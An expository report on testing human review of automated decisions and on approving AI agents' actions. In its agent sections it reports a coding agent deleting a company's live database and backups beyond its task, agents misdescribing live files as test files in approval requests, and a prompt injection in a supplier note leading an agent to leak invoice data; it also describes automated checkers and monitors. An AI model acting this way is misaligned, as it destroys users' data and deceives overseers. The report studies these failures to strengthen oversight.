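At the benefits agency, someone outside the review team could take notices that the agency cancelled after claimants produced their payslips, change the names and dates, and add them to the queue as ordinary drafts. The payment system has to block these seeded notices so that a careless approval costs nobody any money. The agency should also seed some notices that it knows to be correct, both to estimate f and to prevent a reviewer who rejects everything from getting a perfect score.

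Suppose the agency seeds 60 wrong notices over a month, about three a day, and the reviewers catch 18. The best estimate of d, the share of wrong notices that reviewers catch, is 30 per cent. Reviewers who catch every error would have caught all 60, so the test easily distinguishes the two offices that had the same override rate.

The estimate is still rough. A common approximation for the 95 per cent range around an observed share p, from n seeded errors, is:

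p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If five reviewers together catch 30 per cent of 60 seeded errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate is roughly 18 to 42 per cent. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side would take about 320 seeded errors. Sixty errors are also far too few to rank individual reviewers. Each would see about 12, and one who caught four of them might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 14 and 61 per cent.

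Once the agency has estimates of d and f, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the system's error rate:

e = (o − f) / (d − f)

Suppose reviewers override 2.45 per cent of notices (49 in 2,000). If they catch 30 per cent of wrong notices (d) and mistakenly override 1 per cent of correct ones (f), then 5 per cent of notices are wrong. If d could be anywhere from 18 to 42 per cent, the error rate could be between about 3.5 and 8.5 per cent, and the agency could be sending between about 40 and 140 wrong notices a day. Uncertainty about f would widen these ranges further. Still, an agency that knew only its override rate could not even rule out an error rate of zero.

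Seeded errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to include. Cancelled notices come from claimants who complained, so they leave out errors that no claimant noticed. An invented claimant has no employer to telephone, so unless a colleague plays the employer, the test can measure how well reviewers read a file but not whether a call would have settled the matter.

Ordinary seeding doesn't show whether anyone would notice a fault that runs through many cases. To test that, the agency could seed 20 notices with the same fault from the same employer, so that each reviewer sees about four, and record whether anyone reports the pattern and how soon. The EDPS recommends giving operators the authority to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect such a problem. This test would also show whether they use that authority.

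Seeding errors to test reviewers may change how they behave. If the software makes 20 errors a day and the agency seeds another 20, reviewers meet errors twice as often and will probably pay more attention. This is a good reason to seed errors permanently, but if an office seeds them for only one intensive week, that week's catch rate will overstate how well its reviewers perform afterwards. Reviewers should know that the agency seeds errors, but not which ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends such tests only where they do not impair operators' performance or affect the public, and wants failures to lead to a search for causes rather than for someone to blame.

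Seeding errors to test reviewers works best when the right answer is clear, but some outputs are wrong only in someone's judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which could count as unfair under a benchmark the developer has set. But one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal, and the reviewer or a supervisor will often have to decide whether to treat the difference as unfair. An organisation that seeded this list as an "error" would mainly be testing whether reviewers agreed with whoever wrote the test.

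### Four conditions for effective oversight

A low catch rate doesn't show whether reviewers are tired, badly informed or under pressure, and each of these problems needs a different remedy. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person can do this effectively only under four conditions.

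Sterz and colleagues call the first condition causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reject button usually provides it, but they warn of "pseudo-options" that only seem to. At the benefits agency, for example, a reviewer might reject a notice because an employer reported the same wages twice. The rejection stops that draft, but the software will draft the notice again every night that the records still don't match, until one of the five reviewers approves it and the claimant receives it.

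Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect. Reviewers who see only a score, a sum and a draft letter lack this access, and so do reviewers who have the full file but just 54 seconds to read it.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, and Sterz and colleagues include attention in it. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander, that person lacks self-control in this sense, however conscientious they are. The EDPS calls this condition "agency" and connects it with reviewers' freedom to override. That freedom is important, but focusing on it makes boredom easier to overlook.

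The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the person wants to reduce the risk. Someone who mainly wants to clear the queue by five o'clock may meet every other condition and still approve bad notices. Gaube and colleagues make a related point about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. Managers can use this to check whether blame is fair. If the agency wouldn't accept that a reviewer had the power, knowledge and self-control to stop a wrong notice, it can't reasonably discipline the reviewer for sending it.

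The conditions are less useful for predicting how many errors a reviewer will catch, because they depend on words like "sufficient" and "suitable". The participants in the heart-sound experiment were free to reject the AI's answers, yet they often accepted wrong ones after it had failed. They arguably lacked sufficient epistemic access, since they didn't realise that the AI had failed, but nobody would have known this without running the experiment.

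The conditions are therefore most useful after a test, when they can help explain why reviewers missed errors. Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge requirement into three parts: whether the right information is available, whether the person notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The agency's logs can help distinguish them. A reviewer who never opened the file of a seeded case probably needs more time or a better screen. One who opened it but missed a duplicate entry on the fourth page may need the software to highlight duplicates. A reviewer who saw that the employer pays every two weeks but still treated the difference as fraud needs training.

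### What the regulators recommend

The EDPS based its 2025 recommendations on these conditions. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted companies, public bodies and academics on its draft and published the final guidance in July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists four themes: people, technology and design, process, and governance.

A few weeks later, the authority applied that guidance to the Dutch tax administration, which was using more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. The tax administration reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15 per cent. In an annex to its letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the authority told the tax administration to find out whether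 the reported involvement was meaningful. Besides having the competence and authority that the EU guidelines already call for, employees must understand in outline how the tool selects cases, be able to consider what the taxpayer can add, and be willing to go against the tool. If time pressure or an unclear system hinders them, the decision may still count as solely automated.

Neither regulator presents its measures as a recipe, and the evidence for them is uneven.

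#### Information the system lacks

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking whether reviewers have, or can get, more information than the algorithm. One of its examples is a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary amount into a suspiciously large one. A person would quickly recognise this as a typing error. Another example is an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

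Giving reviewers information that the system lacks is the measure with the best support from field studies, because the child protection workers who handled risk scores well had information that the scores left out. Most of the bail judges also had such information but used it badly, so the agency should choose carefully what to add. For a recovery notice, the dates on a payslip are more useful than a long case history.

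Gathering information can also harm the claimant. The Dutch draft warns that further investigation can itself have a serious effect on someone, and that data protection law limits what an organisation may collect. A call to an employer reveals that the claimant receives benefits and may be in trouble, so the reviewer should usually call the claimant first.

The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. People tend to hold on to the first figure or label they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so the agency could show reviewers the wage records first and the score later. Both regulators also suggest that reviewers record a judgement before they see the output, although this did not help in the heart-sound experiment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes another use for independent judgements, which doesn't require them to improve decisions. Reviewers decide a few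 cases without the algorithm, and the organisation compares their decisions with its outputs. If reviewers disagree with 10% of the drafts when working alone but override only 2.5% when they see them, this suggests that they defer to the drafts, though the agency still needs to find out whether the reviewers or the drafts were right.

#### Reasons for agreeing

The EDPS mentions that operators may have to explain why they reject an output, but does not suggest the same for accepting one. Requiring reasons only for rejection makes agreement quicker, as it did in the Home Office's casework software. Asking reviewers to explain either decision would remove that advantage and leave a record of why they approved wrong notices.

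The evidence for this is indirect. The Polish counsellors had to justify each change and made very few, but they also had little time and feared scrutiny, so it is unclear how much the form contributed. Requiring a reason also doesn't guarantee thought, because most people would start pasting in a stock phrase such as "figures checked" after a week of writing it.

A better form would ask for a fact that the reviewer can find only by looking in the file, such as the pay period that the employer's figure covers. An auditor could later check the answer against the file. If answering takes two minutes, doing it for all 180 properly reviewed notices would use six of the team's 30 hours, and doing it for a random tenth would use 36 minutes. The form would have to appear before the reviewer chose to approve or reject, so that it didn't favor either choice. The agency could try the form with half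 its reviewers for a month, then swap, and compare how many seeded errors each half caught with and without it.

#### Limits on workload

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after emotionally demanding or high-stakes decisions. At ten minutes per notice, each of the agency's reviewers would have a maximum of 36 notices a day.

The limit protects claimants only if notices above it wait for review. With 2,000 drafts arriving daily and 180 leaving, the backlog would reach 36,400 after 20 working days, and the agency would soon face proposals to approve it in bulk. The agency therefore also needs to limit how many drafts enter the queue, for instance by raising the score that triggers a notice.

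Some workloads clearly make review impossible, as 1.2 seconds per claim did at Cigna, but there is much less evidence on how much time is enough. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had no queue and still missed errors, so extra time may help little if reviewers don't know what to look for.

An agency can test how much time its own reviewers need. It could randomly give them two, five, ten or 20 minutes for different batches, with 60 seeded errors at each length, and see where the catch rate stops rising. A test of that size would distinguish a catch rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent, but not reliably from one of 40 per cent. The agency's staffing now depends on a guess of ten minutes, so even a rough answer would be an improvement.

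The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, where one person reviews another's decision, from parallel checks, where two people decide without knowing each other's answer. Two reviewers who each caught 30 per cent of errors independently would together catch 51 per cent, but assigning two to every notice would leave the agency's five reviewers only 27 seconds each per notice. The two reviewers' mistakes would not be independent, though, because both would see the same misleading draft. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they also found a risk that each might leave the responsibility to the other.

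#### Explanations and confidence scores

Both regulators want reviewers to understand how a system reached its output, but an explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in written cases. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong treatment and added a limited but easily understood explanation.

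Other studies cited by the EDPS have conflicting results. Work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests that explanations can reduce overreliance, especially when the task is hard and the explanation simple, while work by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can increase it. The results may differ partly because people use the word "explanation" for different things. An explanation such as "High risk because of an income mismatch" gives the reviewer a reason to agree. If the explanation is instead "The employer reported £1,240 on 3 April and £1,240 on 17 April", the reviewer can compare the two entries and may find that one is a duplicate. The assistant that helped reviewers of debt claims cited its evidence in this second way, and their accuracy improved.

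The EDPS also recommends showing a confidence score, a number indicating how certain the system is. Sterz and colleagues report that the benefits of such scores have been inconsistent. The way a score is displayed can influence reviewers too, since a risk score in red may look like a finding of fraud before they have read anything. The agency's existing score estimates how likely an overpayment is, so it already serves as a kind of confidence score. A high score seems as likely to discourage a reviewer from checking as a low one is to prompt a check.

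### Sending only uncertain cases to people

The agency could also use confidence scores to choose which notices to review. If it can properly review only 180 a day, it could have the software select the 180 with the lowest scores and send the rest without review.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version called conformal prediction. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

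Selective review works better when more of the errors are among the uncertain cases. Suppose 40 of the agency's 100 daily errors are among the 180 least certain notices, and a ten-minute review catches 80 per cent of the errors it covers. The 40 and the 80 per cent are invented figures.

| Plan | Notices reviewed | Errors caught | Wrong notices sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All notices, 54 seconds each** | 2,000 | 30 | 70 |
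| **180 random notices, ten minutes each** | 180 | 7 | 93 |
| **180 least certain notices, ten minutes each** | 180 | 32 | 68 |
| **All notices, ten minutes each, 56 reviewers** | 2,000 | 80 | 20 |

On these assumptions, selective review catches slightly more errors than a glance at every notice. Its reviewers also wrongly change far fewer correct notices, because they handle fewer of them. But if only 20 of the errors were among the uncertain cases, selective review would catch 16, about half as many as a glance at every notice would.

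No person sees the other errors, where the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. When an employer reports the same month's wages twice, the gap between the records widens, so the software assigns a higher confidence to an overpayment. The misplaced comma in the Dutch example has the same effect. A confidence score can measure how strongly the recorded data support a conclusion, but not whether the data are true. Software that applies a fixed rule may report no uncertainty at all. MiDAS could divide a quarter's wages by the number of weeks and get an exact weekly figure that was wrong for every week.

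Conformal prediction doesn't remove this problem. A 95 per cent guarantee allows one set in 20 to leave out the right answer, and some of those sets will contain a single wrong answer that no person reviews. The guarantee is also an average over cases like those used to set up the system, so it can fail for a small group of claimants with unusual work, or after employers change how they report wages.

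The EDPS says more generally that automated systems often cannot reliably judge their own limits, and that even a system that detects its uncertainty may have no way to hand the case to a person. It suggests that welfare software should refer a case to a person when, for example, income records conflict with what someone has declared. That rule is sensible for software that handles every claim, but at the agency every draft notice starts from such a conflict, so the rule would send all 2,000 to a person.

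Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases partly remedies this. The agency could use 150 of its daily reviews for the least certain notices and 30 for notices drawn at random from the rest. After 20 working days, it would have checked 600 confident notices. If 60 of each day's roughly 1,800 confident notices are wrong, a careful check of those 600 should find about 20 errors. The agency could then estimate that roughly 2 to 5 per cent of all confident notices are wrong. If eight of the 20 errors came from duplicated wages, the agency would know to fix the duplication.

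The sample helps future claimants more than present ones. The EDPS notes that people outside a sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It recommends covering different groups and sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. Under the ICO's guidance, spot checks do not count as human involvement in the cases they don't check, so sampling does not change the legal position of the unsampled notices.

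The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in random people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume that everyone they review is a suspect. In its letter to the tax administration, it recommends using a random sample as a reference to check whether a tool selects some groups too often. It also expects the tax administration to show that its selection finds more violations than random checks would. At the benefits agency, reviewing unselected claimants would reveal overpayments that the software misses, but it would also subject people to scrutiny when nobody has reason to suspect them, so reviewers should do as much of this review as they can from existing records.

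### From a checklist to a test

An auditor can easily check many of the regulators' measures, such as whether reviewers attended training, whether the screen has a reject button and whether a document sets a maximum workload. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an organisation can pass such a checklist without having effective oversight. The alternative is to watch reviewers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

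Langer and colleagues also explain why organisations may avoid such tests. The tests require staff who know how to run experiments, which a small business may not have, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist results are unclear.

That order makes sense because an agency can find a missing reject button without running an experiment. But the agency could satisfy every item on the checklist and still have reviewers who catch only 30 per cent of errors. For decisions as serious as a fraud finding, it seems better to run at least a small seeded test even if the checklist shows no problems. The agency already has the material in its cancelled notices, so the test would mainly require staff time.

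The agency should decide what result it needs before it runs the test. Langer and colleagues point out that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, includes a written test plan with the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. The agency might require reviewers to catch at least 70 per cent of seeded errors and wrongly change no more than 2 per cent of correct notices. If reviewers caught 50 of 60 seeded errors, the range would be about 74 to 93 per cent, all of it above the target. If they caught 45, the estimate would be 75 per cent but the range would start at about 64, so the agency would have to seed more errors before it could be reasonably sure that reviewers met the target.

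A review step needs retesting even after it passes. The EDPS recommends reassessing the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, because an update can make reviewers' training obsolete. It also recommends periodically testing how well operators decide without the system, which could reveal a loss of skill. The agency should also repeat its test whenever its queue grows.

If the reviewers fail, fixing the system may be better than adding more review. The EDPS thinks a system that often needs human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the risk. If 40 of the agency's 100 daily errors came from duplicated wage entries, an automatic check for duplicates would prevent more wrong notices than all five reviewers catch at 54 seconds per draft, and it would leave them fewer drafts to read.

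The EDPS also reports the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal that organisations publish the results of such tests. The benefits agency prints "A member of our staff has reviewed this decision" on every notice. If it also published its catch rate of 30 per cent, claimants could better judge whether to check the figures themselves.

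## How should people approve the actions of AI agents?

A reviewer at the benefits agency decides whether a single notice goes out, but the user of an AI agent can face dozens of smaller decisions during one task. To pay a supplier, the agent might open an email, find the matching order, edit the supplier's record, send the money and delete the email. The user may have to approve each action, usually in the middle of other work, and a series of acceptable actions can still produce a result the user would have refused.

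In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a note from one supplier lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is the right recipient. To refuse it, the user would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

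The agent often writes the summary that the user reads before approving an action. If it has mistaken live files for test files, it will call them test files when it asks to delete them. A user who relies on that summary can't notice the mistake.

### How often users approve

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Both articles describe the high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

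A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, for the same reason that a low override rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. OpenAI has published comparable figures for its agent, Codex, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's typical case, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed the user's permission, and a separate AI reviewer refused seven of them. If seven is about right, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 per cent of the requests.

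Anthropic's better evidence comes from what was in effect a seeded-error test. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

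Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to do badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which could explain a low catch rate but not why it fell as sessions went on. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the fall, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

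In an earlier evaluation, the automated check let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Many users turn approval requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful user could not have judged it.

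### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The user has to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also lose skill as they do less of the work themselves, a problem Bainbridge warned about in plant operators.

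They add that users' approvals could also affect how agents behave. Developers often use approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and reads easily, training on their approvals will produce more confident, easily read summaries, which are harder to question.

The paper only reviews other people's research. Its evidence for shortcuts and fatigue is fairly direct. Its evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from studies of other kinds of work, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction that the paper does not test.

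One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. This shows that an agent's mistakes can do more harm, but not that people can't learn. Anthropic's usage data, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), gives some sign that they do. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from approving each action in advance to stopping the agent when necessary, which only works if they have time to intervene.

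### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes founder Jer Crane's account and the response from Railway, which hosted the data.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane said it was doing a routine task in a test environment. It found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by itself. Using an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, it had Railway delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the backups there too. Rental companies lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*.

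When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This account, which news reports called a confession, is better treated as a plausible story, since a language model can produce an explanation of its behaviour without having any record of the cause.

Railway recovered the data. Its dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. That probably protects customers better than a confirmation request would have, because the agent would have asked to delete a test volume and a busy user might well have agreed.

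The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his course website's database to an agent more gradually. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable.

### What makes a second person independent?

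Finance departments dealt with dangerous actions long before AI agents existed. Under dual control, also called maker-checker, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and the second employee can catch the first one's mistakes.

The second person has to be independent for this to work. They need their own login, and the payment system must not let anyone release a payment they entered. They should compare the payment with the invoice, the order and the delivery record, because checking it only against what the first person typed will not reveal a forged invoice. They should gain nothing from the payment and be free to refuse it.

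As in the Uber case, extra approvals add little unless the approvers have independent evidence. In 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent nearly $900 million. All three people who approved the transfer had misunderstood the same settings in the payment software.

An agent can take the first person's place, but the user who approves its work often fails these tests. If the agent works through the user's own account, the payment system can't record which of them released the money. The user may see only the agent's summary. The user also wants the task finished, which conflicts with what Mitchell and colleagues call role separation, the principle that an overseer should not benefit from approving the output.

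Developers are now giving much of the checking to a second AI. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat a permission request as one more obstacle, so a separate agent with no task to finish should judge it. Anthropic also hides the first agent's explanations from the checker, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The checker did worse when Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, but without them it can't always tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

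Having a second model check an agent's actions reproduces two parts of dual control, the separate role and the separate evidence. It protects less against shared misunderstandings, because two similar models may misread a document in the same way. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that with Cursor's automated checker, only about 7 per cent of chats lead to an interruption. A person who gets few requests has a better chance of reading them, which helps if the checker sends the right ones.

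The person also needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's account. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that logs what an agent does and which files it creates from others. They had 80 volunteers judge requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
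| **The exact action** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| **The user's original instructions and a full log** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| **The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, and stating the effect did not help when the harm depended on several linked steps. Real users would probably do worse with any of the displays, because far fewer than half of the requests they see are unsafe.

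### One forged invoice

Suppose the benefits agency uses an AI agent to pay 60 supplier invoices a day. For each one, the agent opens the email, finds the order, checks the delivery record, updates the supplier's details, enters the payment and sends it. A fraudster posing as the company that prints the agency's notices emails a copy of a real $4,800 invoice with a new bank account. The agent saves the new account in the company's record and prepares to pay the invoice. The agency could control the agent in four ways.

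| Control | What the agency sets up | Decisions for staff each day |
|---|---|---|
| **Approving every action** | A person approves each of the six actions | 360 |
| **Approving a plan** | A person approves the day's plan, and the agent must stop if it departs from it | One, plus departures |
| **Limits** | The agent may pay up to $5,000 an invoice and $100,000 a day | Only payments over a limit |
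| **Staging** | The agent prepares payments, and a person releases them at 4 p.m. | One batch of 60 payments |

When staff approve every action, they can't detect the fraud from the payment request, because the amount matches the order and the account matches the record that the agent has just edited. They have to catch it when the agent asks to edit the record, and they can do that only if the request shows the old and new account numbers. With the most helpful display in the experiment, the median approval took 33 seconds. At that rate, 360 approvals would take more than three hours. Approving every action makes more sense for an agent that makes five requests a day.

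People pay more attention to a plan than to a single request. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3 per cent of its individual requests, though many of those who rejected plans may have wanted a different design rather than spotted a danger. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 48 people in which agents took fewer problematic actions when users supervised them through plans, but users' ability to step in once a problem appeared did not improve as much.

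What happens to the $4,800 depends on how the plan is worded. If the plan is to pay matching invoices into the accounts already on file, paying into the new account would depart from it, so the agent has to stop. If the plan includes "update supplier details where needed", the approver has authorised the fraudulent change before the email requesting it arrives. Separate software also has to enforce the plan, because an agent that has misread its task may not recognise that it is departing from the plan.

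The spending limits let the forged invoice through, because $4,800 is under $5,000. They still cap the damage if the fraudster sends 50 invoices. To stop the first one, the agency needs a limit on scope that bars the agent from changing bank details or paying an account that staff have not verified. A written instruction to the agent is not enough, so the agency has to enforce this limit in the payment system by giving the agent a login without those powers.

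Limits also have to allow or forbid an action outright, without referring it back to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved each action blocked 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, while people who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked only 40 per cent. The rule-setters could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. If the agency set its rule for new bank accounts to "ask", it would still be relying on the same tired approver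 as before.

With staging, the agent prepares all 60 payments but sends none. At 4 p.m., a second employee sees them as a list of differences from the agency's existing records. Perhaps three go to accounts that changed that day, and the employee can focus on those. To check the printer's new account, they should call the printer on a number the agency already had, because the fraudster may have put a false one on the invoice.

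If people check an agent's work only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, found that people finished 13.5 per cent sooner when they checked at chosen points along the way than when they checked only at the end, and 81 per cent preferred checking along the way. But their method is designed to reach a correct result as quickly as possible, and it assumes that people can redo a faulty step. The agency can match an invoice again, but it may not get a payment back, so it has to keep the last check before the money leaves, even if that slows the work.

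For the same reason, the agency should hold the payments before they go out, rather than rely on reversing them. A 48-hour undo period would have saved PocketOS because it noticed its loss quickly. But the real printer might wait a month before asking the agency about an unpaid invoice, and by then the fraudster could have emptied the account.

The four controls work best together. The agency could forbid the agent to change bank details, let it prepare payments within the limits, and have a second employee release the batch. Other actions need different combinations, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning each kind of action, such as transfers, deletions and outgoing messages, to an explicit form of oversight. Deleted files can go to a store that the agent cannot empty. The agency can let the agent edit customer records freely if it keeps the old versions and someone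 checks each edit before it leads to a letter or payment.

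## When should an organisation refuse to build?

If testing shows that reviewers miss most of a system's errors and that no affordable change would help them catch more, the organisation has to decide whether to use the system at all. The cheapest time to decide is at a build gate, a checkpoint before development, purchase or launch where someone can refuse a system. But doubtful systems often pass this checkpoint because a promise of human review makes their faults seem manageable.

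### Green's two stages

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before introducing it.

Green argues that officials who think an algorithm needs frequent overrides should improve it or, failing that, stop using it. Oversight policies let them keep the faulty algorithm and add a reviewer. He cites *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without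 the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

As a middle position, a court could treat the score as one factor among several and let it tip only close cases. But the court would need evidence that judges give the score the right weight, and Green found little such evidence.

Some objections would remain even if human reviewers made no mistakes. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which more accurate software could make worse. Gaube and colleagues mention that scholars have similar doubts about relying on human oversight for lethal autonomous weapons.

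Green would require an agency to justify a system in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the system for the decision at all. It checks for "red lines", meaning uses that no level of accuracy would make acceptable. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, by which Green means how transparent it is and how rigorously it has been tested for this task.

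| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the plan involves human oversight, the report must also contain evidence that the oversight works. Green suggests testing it in quick experiments with members of the public, then in experiments with the officials who would use the system, and monitoring it after launch. He would assume that oversight is ineffective until an agency shows otherwise.

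In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for democratic approval. For cities, Green bases his proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposes notice-and-comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft regulation and answers the public's comments. This is a weaker safeguard because the agency still makes the final decision, although courts often check whether it took the comments seriously.

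The report in Green's two-stage scheme seems more useful than the vote that follows it. A council can say whether residents want an automated fraud system, but it will struggle to judge the reviewers unless the report includes the number of errors they caught. Approval also depends on honest information, and Cabinet received a misleading proposal for Robodebt. Publishing that proposal might have done more good than another vote, because welfare lawyers could have read it. Green calls public participation in these decisions an open challenge, and he has not tested his scheme.

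### The case against predicting individuals' futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader case for refusal. It uses "predictive optimization" for systems that learn from data to predict someone's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The benefits agency's software falls outside this definition because, like MiDAS, it looks for overpayments that have already happened.

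"Against Predictive Optimization" examines systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. It identifies 47 examples from a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studies eight closely, including COMPAS, the Allegheny County child protection score and HireVue's hiring software. It describes seven flaws that it argues better engineering cannot remove.

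- **Prediction and intervention.** A correct prediction can still lead to a bad decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, in which case extra tutoring is wasted.
- **The wrong target.** The health software ImpactPro predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, but people with poor access to care can be very ill and cost little.
- **Unfamiliar populations.** Some American courts used a risk tool in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's original data. Its thresholds therefore led to too many detentions.
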